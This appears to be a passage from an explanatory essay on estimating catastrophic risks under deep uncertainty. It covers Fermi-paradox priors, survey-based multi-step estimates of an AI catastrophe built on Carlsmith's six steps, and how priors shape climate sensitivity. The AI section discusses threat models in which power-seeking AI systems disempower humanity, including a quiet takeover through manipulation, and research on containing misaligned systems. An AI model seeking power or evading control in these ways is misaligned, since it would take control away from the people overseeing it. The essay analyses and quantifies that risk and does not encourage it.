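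The galaxy does not appear to be full of civilisations, so Kipping and Lewis argue that SETI can succeed only if *r* is in a narrow band. A search of 10,000 stars, for example, needs *r* to be well above one in 10,000 but not much above 1. Their pessimism, like Tegmark's, depends on a log-uniform prior with no clear lower bound. They do not extend that pessimism to simple life, because a galaxy full of microbes would look the same to us as one without them.

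Evidence from the Earth might narrow the range. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) uses a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, about 200 million years after the oceans formed. This early start might be a selection effect, because evolution needed billions of years to produce anyone who could study the origin of life. Allowing for this, Kipping finds odds of at least 13 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like the Earth. Older evidence from carbon isotopes had given odds of about 9 to 1.

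If fast and slow origins are given equal probability at the start, odds of 13 to 1 for a fast origin would leave a 7% chance that life starts slowly. In the model of Sandberg and colleagues, the chance of an empty galaxy would fall from 52% to roughly 16%. Kipping warns that the date of the common ancestor may be wrong and that Earth-like planets may be rare. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) also favours a fast origin, because it treats life on Earth as old evidence and assesses its likelihood from a time before life began.

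Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) are more cautious in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They say that an optimistic result from 2002 came largely from a prior that unintentionally favoured common life. In their analysis, life's early start on Earth is weak evidence for a fast origin, and it barely distinguishes between slow rates. A rate of one planet in 1,000 predicts the early start about as well as a rate of one in 10<sup>50</sup>. The evidence can therefore lower the total probability that life is rare, but it can't set a lower limit on how common life is.

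People also disagree about whether our own existence is evidence that life is common. Brewer and colleagues describe a method that treats it as strong evidence, since a universe with more observers has more chances to contain someone with exactly your memories. Starting from a log-uniform prior, this method gives a 99.9% chance that life starts on more than one suitable planet in 1,000. They reject it because it leads to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under their own approach, our existence rules out only values so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. Sandberg and colleagues don't count our existence as evidence that life is common, so their case for an empty galaxy should seem much weaker to a reader who accepts the method Brewer and colleagues reject.

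Future surveys may not quickly settle how common life is. *What if we find nothing?* (2025) compares several priors for a survey of other planets. If astronomers reliably checked 50 planets and found no life, the expected frequency of life would be 1.9% under a uniform prior and 1% under one that favours values near 0 and 1. A detection would also be hard to interpret, because unknown chemistry might imitate life. Kipping (2026) calculates in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* that someone with wide priors for both the frequency of life and the rate of false alarms would need to survey at least about 10,000 planets to get strong evidence of life. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory would survey about 25.

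Kipping suggests comparing two groups of planets that should differ in how often they have life but not in how often they produce false alarms. With 24 planets, 24% of the possible outcomes would give strong evidence of life. This method requires an assumption about the two groups, but it doesn't require guessing the false alarm rate.

### What a silent sky implies about extinction

Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson have used the Fermi paradox to argue about humanity's future. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) sets out the reasoning. Suppose there are 10<sup>22</sup> potentially habitable planets. Let *p* be the chance that one of them produces a civilisation like ours, and *q* the chance that such a civilisation later becomes visible across the universe. Since we see no such civilisations, *p* × *q* is probably no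 more than about one in 10<sup>22</sup>, so at least one of them must be tiny. If it is *q*, almost every civilisation at our stage fails to go much further, perhaps because it destroys itself.

On this view, finding life elsewhere would be bad news, because it would suggest that *p* is not so small and that a small *q* is the reason we have seen no signs of other civilizations.

Sandberg and colleagues tested what the silence implies by updating their distributions on several observations. Their results assume that we would recognise aliens if they were there.

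| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median *f*<sub>l</sub> | Median *L* in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisations at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 in a million | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 900,000 |
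| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10<sup>−38</sup> | 1 million |

The median for the origin of life falls by up to 37 orders of magnitude, while the median for *L* falls by at most about half. The silence requires the product of the factors to be low, and in most draws where it is low, the factor with the widest range is the reason. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out.

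A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose someone has 10% credence that nearly all civilisations at our stage fail, and independently 50% credence that life or intelligence is rare enough to explain the silence. Assume the sky would be silent if either is true, and not otherwise. Seeing a silent sky then raises their credence in failure from 10% to 18%. If their credence in rarity were only 1%, it would rise to 92%. In general, seeing a silent sky can multiply the credence in failure by at most one divided by the credence in rarity.

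By this reasoning, someone with even odds on rarity should be up to twice as worried after seeing the silence. This is a bigger increase than "very weak evidence" suggests, but it is far from showing that humanity is probably doomed.

The table is also limited as evidence about survival. The settlement calculation depends on how often civilisations arise, not on how long they remain detectable, so it could not have changed the median for *L* much. Lumina was unable to reproduce that calculation. The SETI pioneer Jill Tarter, quoted by Nadia Drake, points out that *L* measures how long a civilisation's signals last, not how long the civilisation survives, and a transmitter could outlive its makers.

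Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would change if the uncertainty about the past factors shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of becoming detectable were extremely uncertain. Finding that life had started independently on several nearby planets could shrink the uncertainty about its origin. If biologists also had good reason to think intelligence usually follows, failure after our stage would become a much more likely explanation for the silence.

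The effect of such a discovery also depends on whether the factors are linked. Verendel and Häggström divided the path to a visible civilisation into three steps: simple life, a civilisation like ours, and a civilisation visible across the universe. With independent priors, finding simple life elsewhere lowered the expected chance of the last step. When they instead assumed that all three chances were equal, as they might roughly be if some universes favour complexity, the same discovery raised the expected chance of the last step, because success at one step was evidence that the others were likely too.

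Verendel and Häggström consider this last prior too extreme, but it shows that the bad news depends on an assumption about how the steps are related. Sandberg and colleagues looked at two possible links (life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilising whole regions) and found that neither changed their results much.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković claims in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) that the correct solution to the paradox is certain to reveal something about humanity's future. That would be true if civilisations were common but always vanished. But if life hardly ever starts, the lack of any sign of other civilisations should barely change our estimate of the risks to one that already exists.

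### From an empty galaxy to a single disaster

If a single disaster needed nine steps with the same uncertain chances as in the toy example, the credence in it would be one in a billion, the same as if each chance were known to be 0.1. Uncertainty made an empty galaxy much more likely only because 100 billion stars shared the same unknown factors.

A disaster that has had many chances to happen is more like the galaxy. In the earlier example of a disaster with a constant but unknown yearly chance, the log-uniform prior gave a credence of 7.2% for the first year. If the yearly chance were known to be 7.2%, the probability of a century without the disaster would be about one in 1,800. Because the chance is uncertain, the probability is 62%. A century without the disaster should therefore not surprise someone who started with the 7.2% credence, but in the first year they should still have been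 willing to pay for precautions against a 7.2% risk.

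## Simulation of multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe would also be a single disaster, with no past cases and several uncertain steps. In 2022 Bates took one of the methods that Sandberg and colleagues had used on the Drake equation and applied it to survey answers about AI, using the steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. This gave a risk of 1.6%, although the same answers had seemed to imply almost 19%.

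### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to see what they could gain from power over people.

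| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
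| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his total of about 5% "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but Bates found no new figures for the individual steps. Setting the first two steps to 100% would have raised the original total only to 9.9%. So if Carlsmith was still multiplying probabilities for the same six steps, he must have raised at least one of the last four.

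Other researchers reviewed the report and supplied their own probabilities. Their overall estimates had a median of about 9%, but varied so much that Lumina, which later built an interactive version of the model, doubted that any single average of them could be credible.

### Mixing 42 people's answers

Bates was writing for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that changed its mind about AI. The fund estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if advanced AI was built, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change its approach.

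Bates surveyed readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's steps, but assumed that someone would build advanced AI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately used AI to wipe out humanity.

Each simulation picked one person's answer for each of the six steps at random and multiplied the answers, so it could combine an optimist's answer to the first step with a pessimist's answer to the second. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 results was 1.6%.

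Bates explains that many simulations gave low results because a high probability for one step can't make up for a low probability for another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the total. This doesn't show that the credence should be low. Bates compared the 1.6% with a "naïve" estimate of 18.7%, which was a different kind of average, and readers asked for several other averages in the comments under the essay.

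| How the answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Mix different people's answers and multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The 18.7% comes from taking the geometric mean of odds for each step and multiplying the six results. Bates agreed with a commenter that this changed the method halfway through the calculation. The figure is high because many people gave answers close to 100% for some steps, and the geometric mean of odds gives such answers a lot of influence. If three people say 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the geometric mean of odds gives 99%, while the arithmetic mean is 83%. When the steps are multiplied before averaging, the extreme results are mostly very small, so they pull the geometric mean of odds down instead of up.

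The arithmetic means in the first two rows are almost the same, 9.74% and 9.65%. This is expected, because mixing makes the six factors independent. The small difference comes from chance variation between simulations and a few missing answers. Including the full spread of opinion therefore barely changed the credence. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from applying the geometric mean of odds at a different stage.

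There are sometimes good reasons to pool opinions using the geometric mean of odds, but here it gives 1.6%, 2.3% or 18.7% depending on when it is applied, and those reasons do not show which figure is right. It is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, 1.6% became about 7%. Bates had already changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, because the calculation does not work with 0% or 100%.

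One commenter used two coins to show why the choice of average matters for decisions. You win only if both land heads. The first coin is fair, while the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that does so 98% of the time. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so your credence should be 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives only 9%. If you gain $80 for winning and lose $20 otherwise, the bet is worth $5 on average. Someone who relied on the 9% would expect to lose $11 and turn it down.

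Bates replied that both averages were defensible, with a weak preference for the geometric one, and that the important result was the whole distribution. That is a reasonable position on how to describe a set of opinions, but it doesn't justify 1.6% as a betting rate, and the prize depended on the fund changing its probability.

### What mixing does to correlated answers

The arithmetic mean of the simulated probabilities of catastrophe is 9.65% when the simulation mixes different people's answers and 17.3% when it keeps each person's answers together. Another commenter's example shows the main reason for this gap. Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance, so her overall probability of catastrophe is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step a 99% chance, so his is 94%. If they are equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

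Mixing their answers gives a mean of only 2.6%. Of the 64 equally likely ways to choose between Aida's and Bjorn's answers at six steps, only one uses Bjorn's every time. All the others include at least one of Aida's 10% answers, and most include several. The simulation therefore consists mostly of estimates that combine Bjorn's view of some steps with Aida's view of the rest, although neither of them thinks that way.

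Multiplying step by step can give the right answer if the weights change after each step. The average for the first step is 54.5%. If that step happens, it is evidence that Bjorn understands the subject better than Aida, since he thought it much more likely. His weight rises from 50% to 91%, which raises the average for the second step from 54.5% to 91%. Updating the weights this way and multiplying the averages for all six steps gives 47%. Mixing doesn't update the weights, so it uses 54.5% every time.

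Bates preferred to summarize Aida's and Bjorn's views as 0.4%, the geometric mean of odds of their totals, because the arithmetic mean treats Aida's one in a million as if it were about 1%. That is true, but it hardly matters for a bet, because changing Aida's total from one in a million to 1% would raise the credence only from 47.1% to 47.6%.

Bates accepted that mixing might have cut the survey result by about half, but thought this tolerable when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude. The right arithmetic figure depends on why people disagree. 17.3% is correct if each respondent has a complete view of AI and exactly one of them is right, while 9.65% is better if people's mistakes about one step are unrelated to their mistakes about another. Real disagreements are probably somewhere in between. Neither figure corrects for the choice of respondents, who came from websites where AI risk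 is a common worry.

### Evidence that the steps are linked

Bates checked the correlations between the survey answers and found somewhat more than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). Of the 42 respondents, five gave one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. If those 19 low answers had been scattered at random, we would expect fewer than one person to have three or more, but three people did. Bates saw some sign of general optimism in this, but not enough to change the conclusion.

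A critic of multi-step estimates looked for the same pattern among Carlsmith's reviewers. The six steps form 15 pairs, and the reviewers' answers were positively correlated for 13 of them. If each correlation were independently as likely to be positive as negative, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

The critic warns that this should persuade almost nobody. All 15 correlations come from the same few reviewers, so they are not independent, and one reviewer who is pessimistic about every step can make every pair of steps look correlated. The critic also left out one reviewer and divided another's combined figures equally between several steps, which alone makes those steps look alike. The result is consistent with the survey but adds little to it.

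Carlsmith's third step, that alignment is hard, and fifth step, that a takeover succeeds, are probably linked because both depend on how AI progresses. Someone who thinks AI will improve in sudden jumps will probably expect alignment to be hard, because there would be little time to test each system. They will also expect a takeover to be easier, because there would be little time to respond. An analyst can allow for the link by estimating how likely a takeover is *given that* alignment turned out to be hard, but doing this properly means revising their whole picture of AI progress. Failing to revise it enough is one explanation for the "multiple-stage fallacy", the alleged tendency of estimates with many steps to come out too low.

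### Using the distribution to guide research

Bates's better argument is that people should plan differently for high-risk and low-risk worlds, so they should first try to find out which kind they live in. It was worth paying to inspect the reactor that might have a hidden flaw for the same reason.

In the simulations, one of the most informative steps was whether power-seeking AI systems could go on to disempower humanity. Most low-risk results had a low probability at this step, while few high-risk results did. Experts and non-experts also disagreed most about this step. Non-experts put the chance that humanity would fail to stop such systems at roughly 50%, while experts put it at about 75%. Bates concluded that research on containing a misaligned system would do more than research on any other step to show whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world.

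This advice does not depend on the 1.6%, but it assumes that the spread of answers reflects something we could find out about the world. One commenter imagined two people who would both tell Bates that the chance of survival is 50%. The first thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, which no research could predict. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, which would make the chance of survival 99%, or very hard, which would make it 1%, and that nobody yet knows which. Research could be extremely valuable if the second person is right, but useless if the first is.

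The finding that half of the simulated worlds have a risk below 3% describes combinations of people's opinions. Someone with a credence of 10% could be sure that the risk is close to 10%, think it equally likely to be 1% or 19%, or think there is a 10% chance that it is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask people what they are uncertain about and what evidence would change their minds. Disagreement between people is still a sensible guide to what to investigate first.

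### When the list of steps is wrong

The analysis so far takes Carlsmith's six steps as given. Bates searched for models that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and assigned them probabilities, and found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews that used the same structure.

To test the effect of greater uncertainty within that structure, Lumina started from Carlsmith's figures and gradually widened the range around each one. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changed. Lumina also pointed out that the effect on the median reverses if the steps are instead things that must all go *right* for humanity to survive.

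Suppose there are six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. If catastrophe requires all six, the mean risk is 4.7% and the median is 3.3%. If survival requires all six, the mean risk is 95.3% and the median is 96.7%. Someone using the median would conclude that uncertainty about the steps lowers the risk in the first case and raises it in the second. In both cases, the mean risk is the same as it would be if every step had a known probability of 60%.

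The choice of list therefore matters much more than the width of the ranges. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares favours the second kind, which lists requirements for survival, because many groups could build a dangerous system and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Others reply that humanity survived earlier dangers, such as the Cold War, without a complete plan. Any true list of conditions for catastrophe can be rewritten as a list of ways to escape, so the two framings must agree if people apply them consistently. In practice, it is easy for a list of steps to disaster to leave out other routes to it, and for a list of requirements for survival to leave out ways of surviving without meeting them all.

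Carlsmith's total leaves out catastrophes that skip any of the six steps. For example, people might build powerful systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a careless developer might not bother with alignment even if it were fairly easy. Participants in a workshop on Lumina's model also found it odd to require $1 trillion of damage for a quiet takeover, in which AI systems might gain control through manipulation or because people legally handed it to them. Such a takeover could reach the fifth step without the fourth.

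How much the estimate leaves out depends on how dangerous those other cases are. Carlsmith's figures imply a 31% chance that the first two steps happen and the third doesn't. A 5% chance of catastrophe in that situation would raise the total from 5.1% to 6.7%, and a 20% chance would raise it to 11.4%. The critic who calculated the reviewers' correlations thinks most of the skipped routes add little, but makes an exception for this one because many individually aligned systems could together produce an outcome that nobody intended.

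Another possible omission is the number of systems. Carlsmith's wording covers all deployed systems as a group, but Bates suspects that people answer with one system in mind. If each of 50 systems independently had a 1% chance of taking over, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 39%.

### Adding time to the model

In a second essay, Bates changed the model's structure instead of the ranges. Carlsmith's model doesn't track time, so it can't represent a solution to alignment that arrives after people build advanced AI but before a disaster. In Bates's version, the outcome depends on whether an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic comes first.

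The median respondent to the same survey expected an AI catastrophe, if one happened, in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that used only those medians, the solution would always come too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first. When Bates drew dates from the whole range of answers, the estimated risk of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

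The starting figure is close to the 9.74% in the first row of the table of averages because this time Bates used the arithmetic mean for each step. This makes the comparison fair, unlike the one between 18.7% and 1.6%. Allowing for time cut the mean by about a third, whereas allowing for the spread of opinion about the steps had barely changed it.

The 6.7% is a tentative estimate. The fall in AI risk was partly offset by a higher chance of other disasters, so the chance of a good future rose by less than three percentage points. The model also assumes that a solution removes the danger completely and in a single step. If respondents had already allowed for a timely solution when estimating the probability of each step, the model counts it twice. Bates urges caution about the numbers and offers the essay mainly to show that a neglected assumption can matter a lot.

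Lumina handled doubts about the structure differently, by letting users of its model choose how much weight to give Carlsmith's chain against broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom and the argument that advanced AI would amount to a second intelligent species. This allows for the chain being wrong, but users have to supply both the weights and the alternative probabilities.

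### Risk models since 2025

Regulation has since created demand for such models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced AI models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods, and reports that a workshop with 22 experts found no agreement on what they should be. Research on AI catastrophes remains mostly qualitative, and authors tend to convey deep uncertainty by describing several possible futures without assigning them probabilities.

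Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how often each part breaks, but nobody has such a list for general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation of the nuclear method that traces paths from an AI system's abilities to harm in society. It requires assessors to write down their assumptions and to report risk in bands instead of exact probabilities. A band reflects the uncertainty better than a figure like 5.1%, though assessors still have to decide which band is right.

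One of the two main proposals uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. A network could keep the links that Bates's mixing destroyed, for example by letting the speed of AI progress affect both how hard alignment is and how easy a takeover would be. But experts already struggle to give six probabilities, and a network would need more. An event with five yes-or-no causes requires 32, one for each combination of causes.

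*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a Bayesian network to cyberattacks, a subject with more data. It starts with the risk without AI, then uses indicators of what AI models can do to estimate how much AI adds. Both people and language models supply estimates, and repeated sampling from the network gives a range of results. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide a baseline, but permanent human disempowerment has no equivalent, so the same method would rest much more heavily on opinion there.

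Another tool for linked parameters is the copula, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes in a survey of methods. A copula joins separate distributions with a chosen degree of dependence. Bates could have used one to draw answers that were only partly mixed, which would probably have produced a mean between 9.65% and 17.3%. However, the degree of dependence would have been another uncertain parameter.

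*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that analysts can't assign a probability to something they haven't thought of. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes that people have only imagined. Insurance underwriters, working separately, then estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost. The teams repeat this many times, and each round is meant to move another event out of the unimagined group.

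The idea has a precedent in terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The insurers only had to estimate the damage, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want a frequency, which is much harder to judge for something that has never happened.

The model multiplies frequency by average loss. If a set of imagined disasters would happen once in 200 years, at an average cost of $400 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst who relies on past events and accounts for only a quarter of this loss will underestimate it by $1.5 billion a year.

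This calculation assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which make the total less precise without biasing it. They also consider underwriters who are too anxious, but if no such disaster ever happens, no one can tell whether the estimates are consistently too high or too low. Adding more scenarios would not correct a bias that all the estimates share. The scenarios must also not overlap, or the total will count some dangers twice. If the estimates are unbiased and the scenarios don't overlap, the total is a lower limit on the risk, because it omits scenarios nobody has imagined.

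In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to estimate the probability of extinction. They instead adapt failure-mode analysis, which engineers use to identify how a system could fail and which barriers might stop each failure from spreading. They treat misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers as separate pathways. They also distinguish extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence, because evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

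Sienicki and Sienicki reject using a single formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access for every pathway. A person could do great harm with an AI system that has little autonomy, so a low value for autonomy should not shrink the estimated risk from misuse. For extinction, they also ask why scattered populations would all fail to survive or adapt. That question does not arise in Carlsmith's model, which counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if everyone lives. Their approach shows which links in each pathway need evidence, but a government deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs at least a rough idea of how likely each pathway is, and they leave that estimate to others.

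## Measurement of climate sensitivity and the size of the upper tail

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays doubled. Scientists can measure it, though only roughly, whereas the inputs to models of AI catastrophe are mostly opinions. The danger of extreme global warming depends heavily on how high climate sensitivity could be.

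Jule Charney produced the first modern estimate in 1979. According to Gavin Schmidt's *Climate sensitivity* (2006), he took two climate models, with sensitivities of 2°C and 4°C, and widened the range by half a degree at each end. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, kept the resulting range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C in its reports until 2001. Many later estimates based on measurements could not rule out a sensitivity of 6°C.

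### Dividing by an uncertain feedback

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 extra watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Climate scientists call this the forcing. A warmer planet also radiates more heat into space, and the warming stops when the extra radiation reaches 3.7 watts. The feedback parameter, *λ*, is the number of extra watts per square metre that the planet loses for each degree of warming. The sensitivity in degrees is therefore

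*S* = 3.7 / *λ*

Water vapour, clouds and melting ice affect *λ*. If it is 1.2, the sensitivity is 3.1°C.

Suppose a scientist's credences about the feedback *λ* follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. An overestimate of *λ* is then as likely as an underestimate of the same size. But sensitivity is inversely proportional to *λ*, so it rises steeply as *λ* gets small. There is a 7% chance that the sensitivity is below 2.1°C, one degree below the median, and a 7% chance that it is above 6°C, three degrees above the median.

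The mean sensitivity is infinite even if the scientist rules out feedbacks of zero or less, because the bell curve still gives some probability to feedbacks arbitrarily close to zero, which imply unlimited warming. Ignoring sensitivities above 20°C gives a mean of about 3.5°C. Beyond 100°C, each further tenfold range adds only about 0.1°C to the mean, but there are infinitely many such ranges. The infinite mean is a fault of the model, since no real planet would follow this formula to 1,000°C.

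### Whether research can shrink the tail

In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) argued that this skewed shape is inevitable when feedbacks strongly amplify warming. They write the sensitivity as 1.2/(1 − *f*), where 1.2°C is the warming without feedbacks and *f* is the share of the final warming that feedbacks cause. An *f* of 0.65 gives 3.4°C. The formula closely matched many published distributions. The blog RealClimate pointed out that papers from the 1980s had shown essentially the same result.

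Roe and Baker's bolder claim was that foreseeable research would barely narrow the range. Whether that is true depends on the part of the range. If the mean of *f* is 0.65, cutting its standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5°C and 8°C from 14% to 18%, because some of the probability removed from the extreme tail moves into this band. But the chance of more than 8°C, including runaway warming, falls from 25% to 2%. Roe and Baker acknowledge that the chance of very large warming falls steadily as the uncertainty in *f* shrinks.

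Hannart and colleagues (2009) replied that, even within this framework, reducing uncertainty about feedbacks narrows the range of sensitivity almost proportionally. For example, halving the standard deviation of *f* from 0.2 to 0.1 shrinks the middle half of the distribution from 2.5–5.6°C to 2.9–4.2°C. In *roe and baker* (2007), a post on the blog julesandjames, the climate scientist James Annan also accepted the skew but not the claim that it prevents more precise estimates. Because several critics had questioned the skew, Roe and Armour (2011) later re-examined the assumptions behind it. Better measurements shrink the extreme tail more than any other part of the distribution, so the skew is a poor reason to give up on measurement.

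### The dispute over priors

Scientists also need a prior to turn a measurement into a probability distribution. In *Constraining climate forecasts*, Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005) showed that estimates of sensitivity depend critically on this choice. They proposed a uniform prior on the quantity being forecast. For forecasts of warming this century, they reported a sensitivity range of 1.4°C to 4.1°C, with a median of 2.4°C. But a uniform prior on sensitivity itself put the top of the 5–95% range at 11.6°C. In a 2014 correction, Frame and colleagues raised this to 14.5°C after the critic Nic Lewis found a mistake in their method. They said their main conclusion about the importance of priors still stood.

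Annan and Julia Hargreaves agreed that priors matter but rejected the uniform one. In *comment on frame et al* (2006), on julesandjames, Annan points out that a uniform prior makes a sensitivity between 10°C and 20°C ten times as likely as one between 2.5°C and 3.5°C. The results also depend on which quantity the prior is uniform over, just as indifference about a cube's size gives different answers for its side length and its volume. If a measurement gives 2 ± 0.5, the chance that the true value exceeds 3 is 2.3% with a uniform prior on the quantity, but 7.8% with a uniform prior on its fourth power.

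They also disagreed about what an estimate is for. Frame and colleagues wanted to know what someone with no previous knowledge could learn from a study. Annan thinks users want the best estimate from everything scientists know. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, illustrate the difference with a man who drops a stone from head height. A colleague times the fall at 0.6 seconds, using a stopwatch with a standard error of 0.25 seconds. If the probabilities for the true time are based on that measurement alone, there is a 16% chance that the man is less than 60 cm tall. Someone who knows how tall men are would learn almost nothing about his height from the measurement.

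Annan and Hargreaves then combined three kinds of climate evidence with three priors. The third prior, a half-Cauchy distribution, has a fat tail and assigns a 50% probability to sensitivities above 5°C. The table shows the resulting 5–95% ranges.

| Evidence | Uniform prior on feedback | Uniform prior on sensitivity, up to 10°C | Half-Cauchy prior on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year changes in heat balance and temperature | 1.1–3.2°C | 1.2–6.9°C | 1.2–5.2°C |
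| Warming since the 19th century | 1.0–3.1°C | 1.2–6.3°C | 1.1–5.0°C |
| Cooling in the last ice age | 0.5–3.0°C | 1.0–4.2°C | 1.0–3.8°C |

The first row uses a measured feedback of 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7. Sensitivities of 50°C and 500°C would mean feedbacks of 0.07 and 0.007, which are too close for the measurement to distinguish. With a uniform prior on sensitivity, the top of the range therefore depends on where the prior is capped. The chance that sensitivity exceeds 6°C is about 7% with a cap of 10°C, 14% with a cap of 20°C, and 32% with a cap of 100°C. A uniform prior on the feedback gives less than 1%.

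Ice-age evidence directly limits how high climate sensitivity could be. Annan and Hargreaves estimate that the planet was about 5°C colder, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, in response to a forcing of about 9 watts per square metre. A sensitivity of 6°C would have made it nearly 15°C colder. The choice of prior therefore moves the top of the ice-age range by only 1.2°C, compared with 3.7°C in the first row. Data can shrink the upper tail if extreme sensitivities would have produced visibly different observations; otherwise, the tail's size depends on the prior.

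A uniform prior on the feedback isn't neutral either, since it strongly favours low sensitivities. Lewis prefers to use a statistical rule that derives the prior from how informative the measurements are at each value. *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (Lewis, 2014) reanalyses the data that Frame and colleagues had used. Compared with his preferred methods, a uniform prior on sensitivity raised the median by almost 50% and nearly tripled the top of the range. Lewis also argues that high sensitivities would have warmed the oceans more than has been observed. He says the IPCC's 2007 report applied a uniform prior to the satellite study in the first row, which raised the study's upper bound from about 3.5°C to 14.2°C.

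Annan and Hargreaves object that Lewis's kind of prior gives no weight to possibilities that the measurements can't detect. This is a serious fault in a risk assessment, because a danger may exist even if the measurements can't detect it. Their fat-tailed prior avoids this fault and still gives a much smaller tail than the uniform prior.

In a 2011 paper, they complained that most of the recent estimates gave sensitivities above 6°C a probability of more than 5%. With priors they considered reasonable, the 95% limit was close to 4°C, and they suggested that the IPCC could be 95% confident that the sensitivity was below 4.5°C. The climate scientist Judith Curry disagrees in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (Curry, 2011), arguing that scientists know too little to justify such probabilities and that a firm upper limit may offer false comfort. Her main evidence is that climate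 models share known faults, so the spread of their results need not match the real uncertainty. This is a good objection to treating a collection of models as a probability distribution, but it has less force against limits based on past temperatures.

### How far the range has narrowed

Combining several weak measurements can also give a much stronger one. Annan and Hargreaves combined three in *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity* (2006). RealClimate lists the range from each: 1°C to 10°C from 20th-century warming, 1.5°C to 6°C from the cooling after volcanic eruptions, and −0.6°C to 6.1°C from the last ice age. The combined range was much narrower than any of these. If each of three independent measurements makes 6°C a fifth as likely as 3°C, together they make it 1/125 as likely. As with the safety arguments for colliders, the gain is smaller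 if the measurements share an error.

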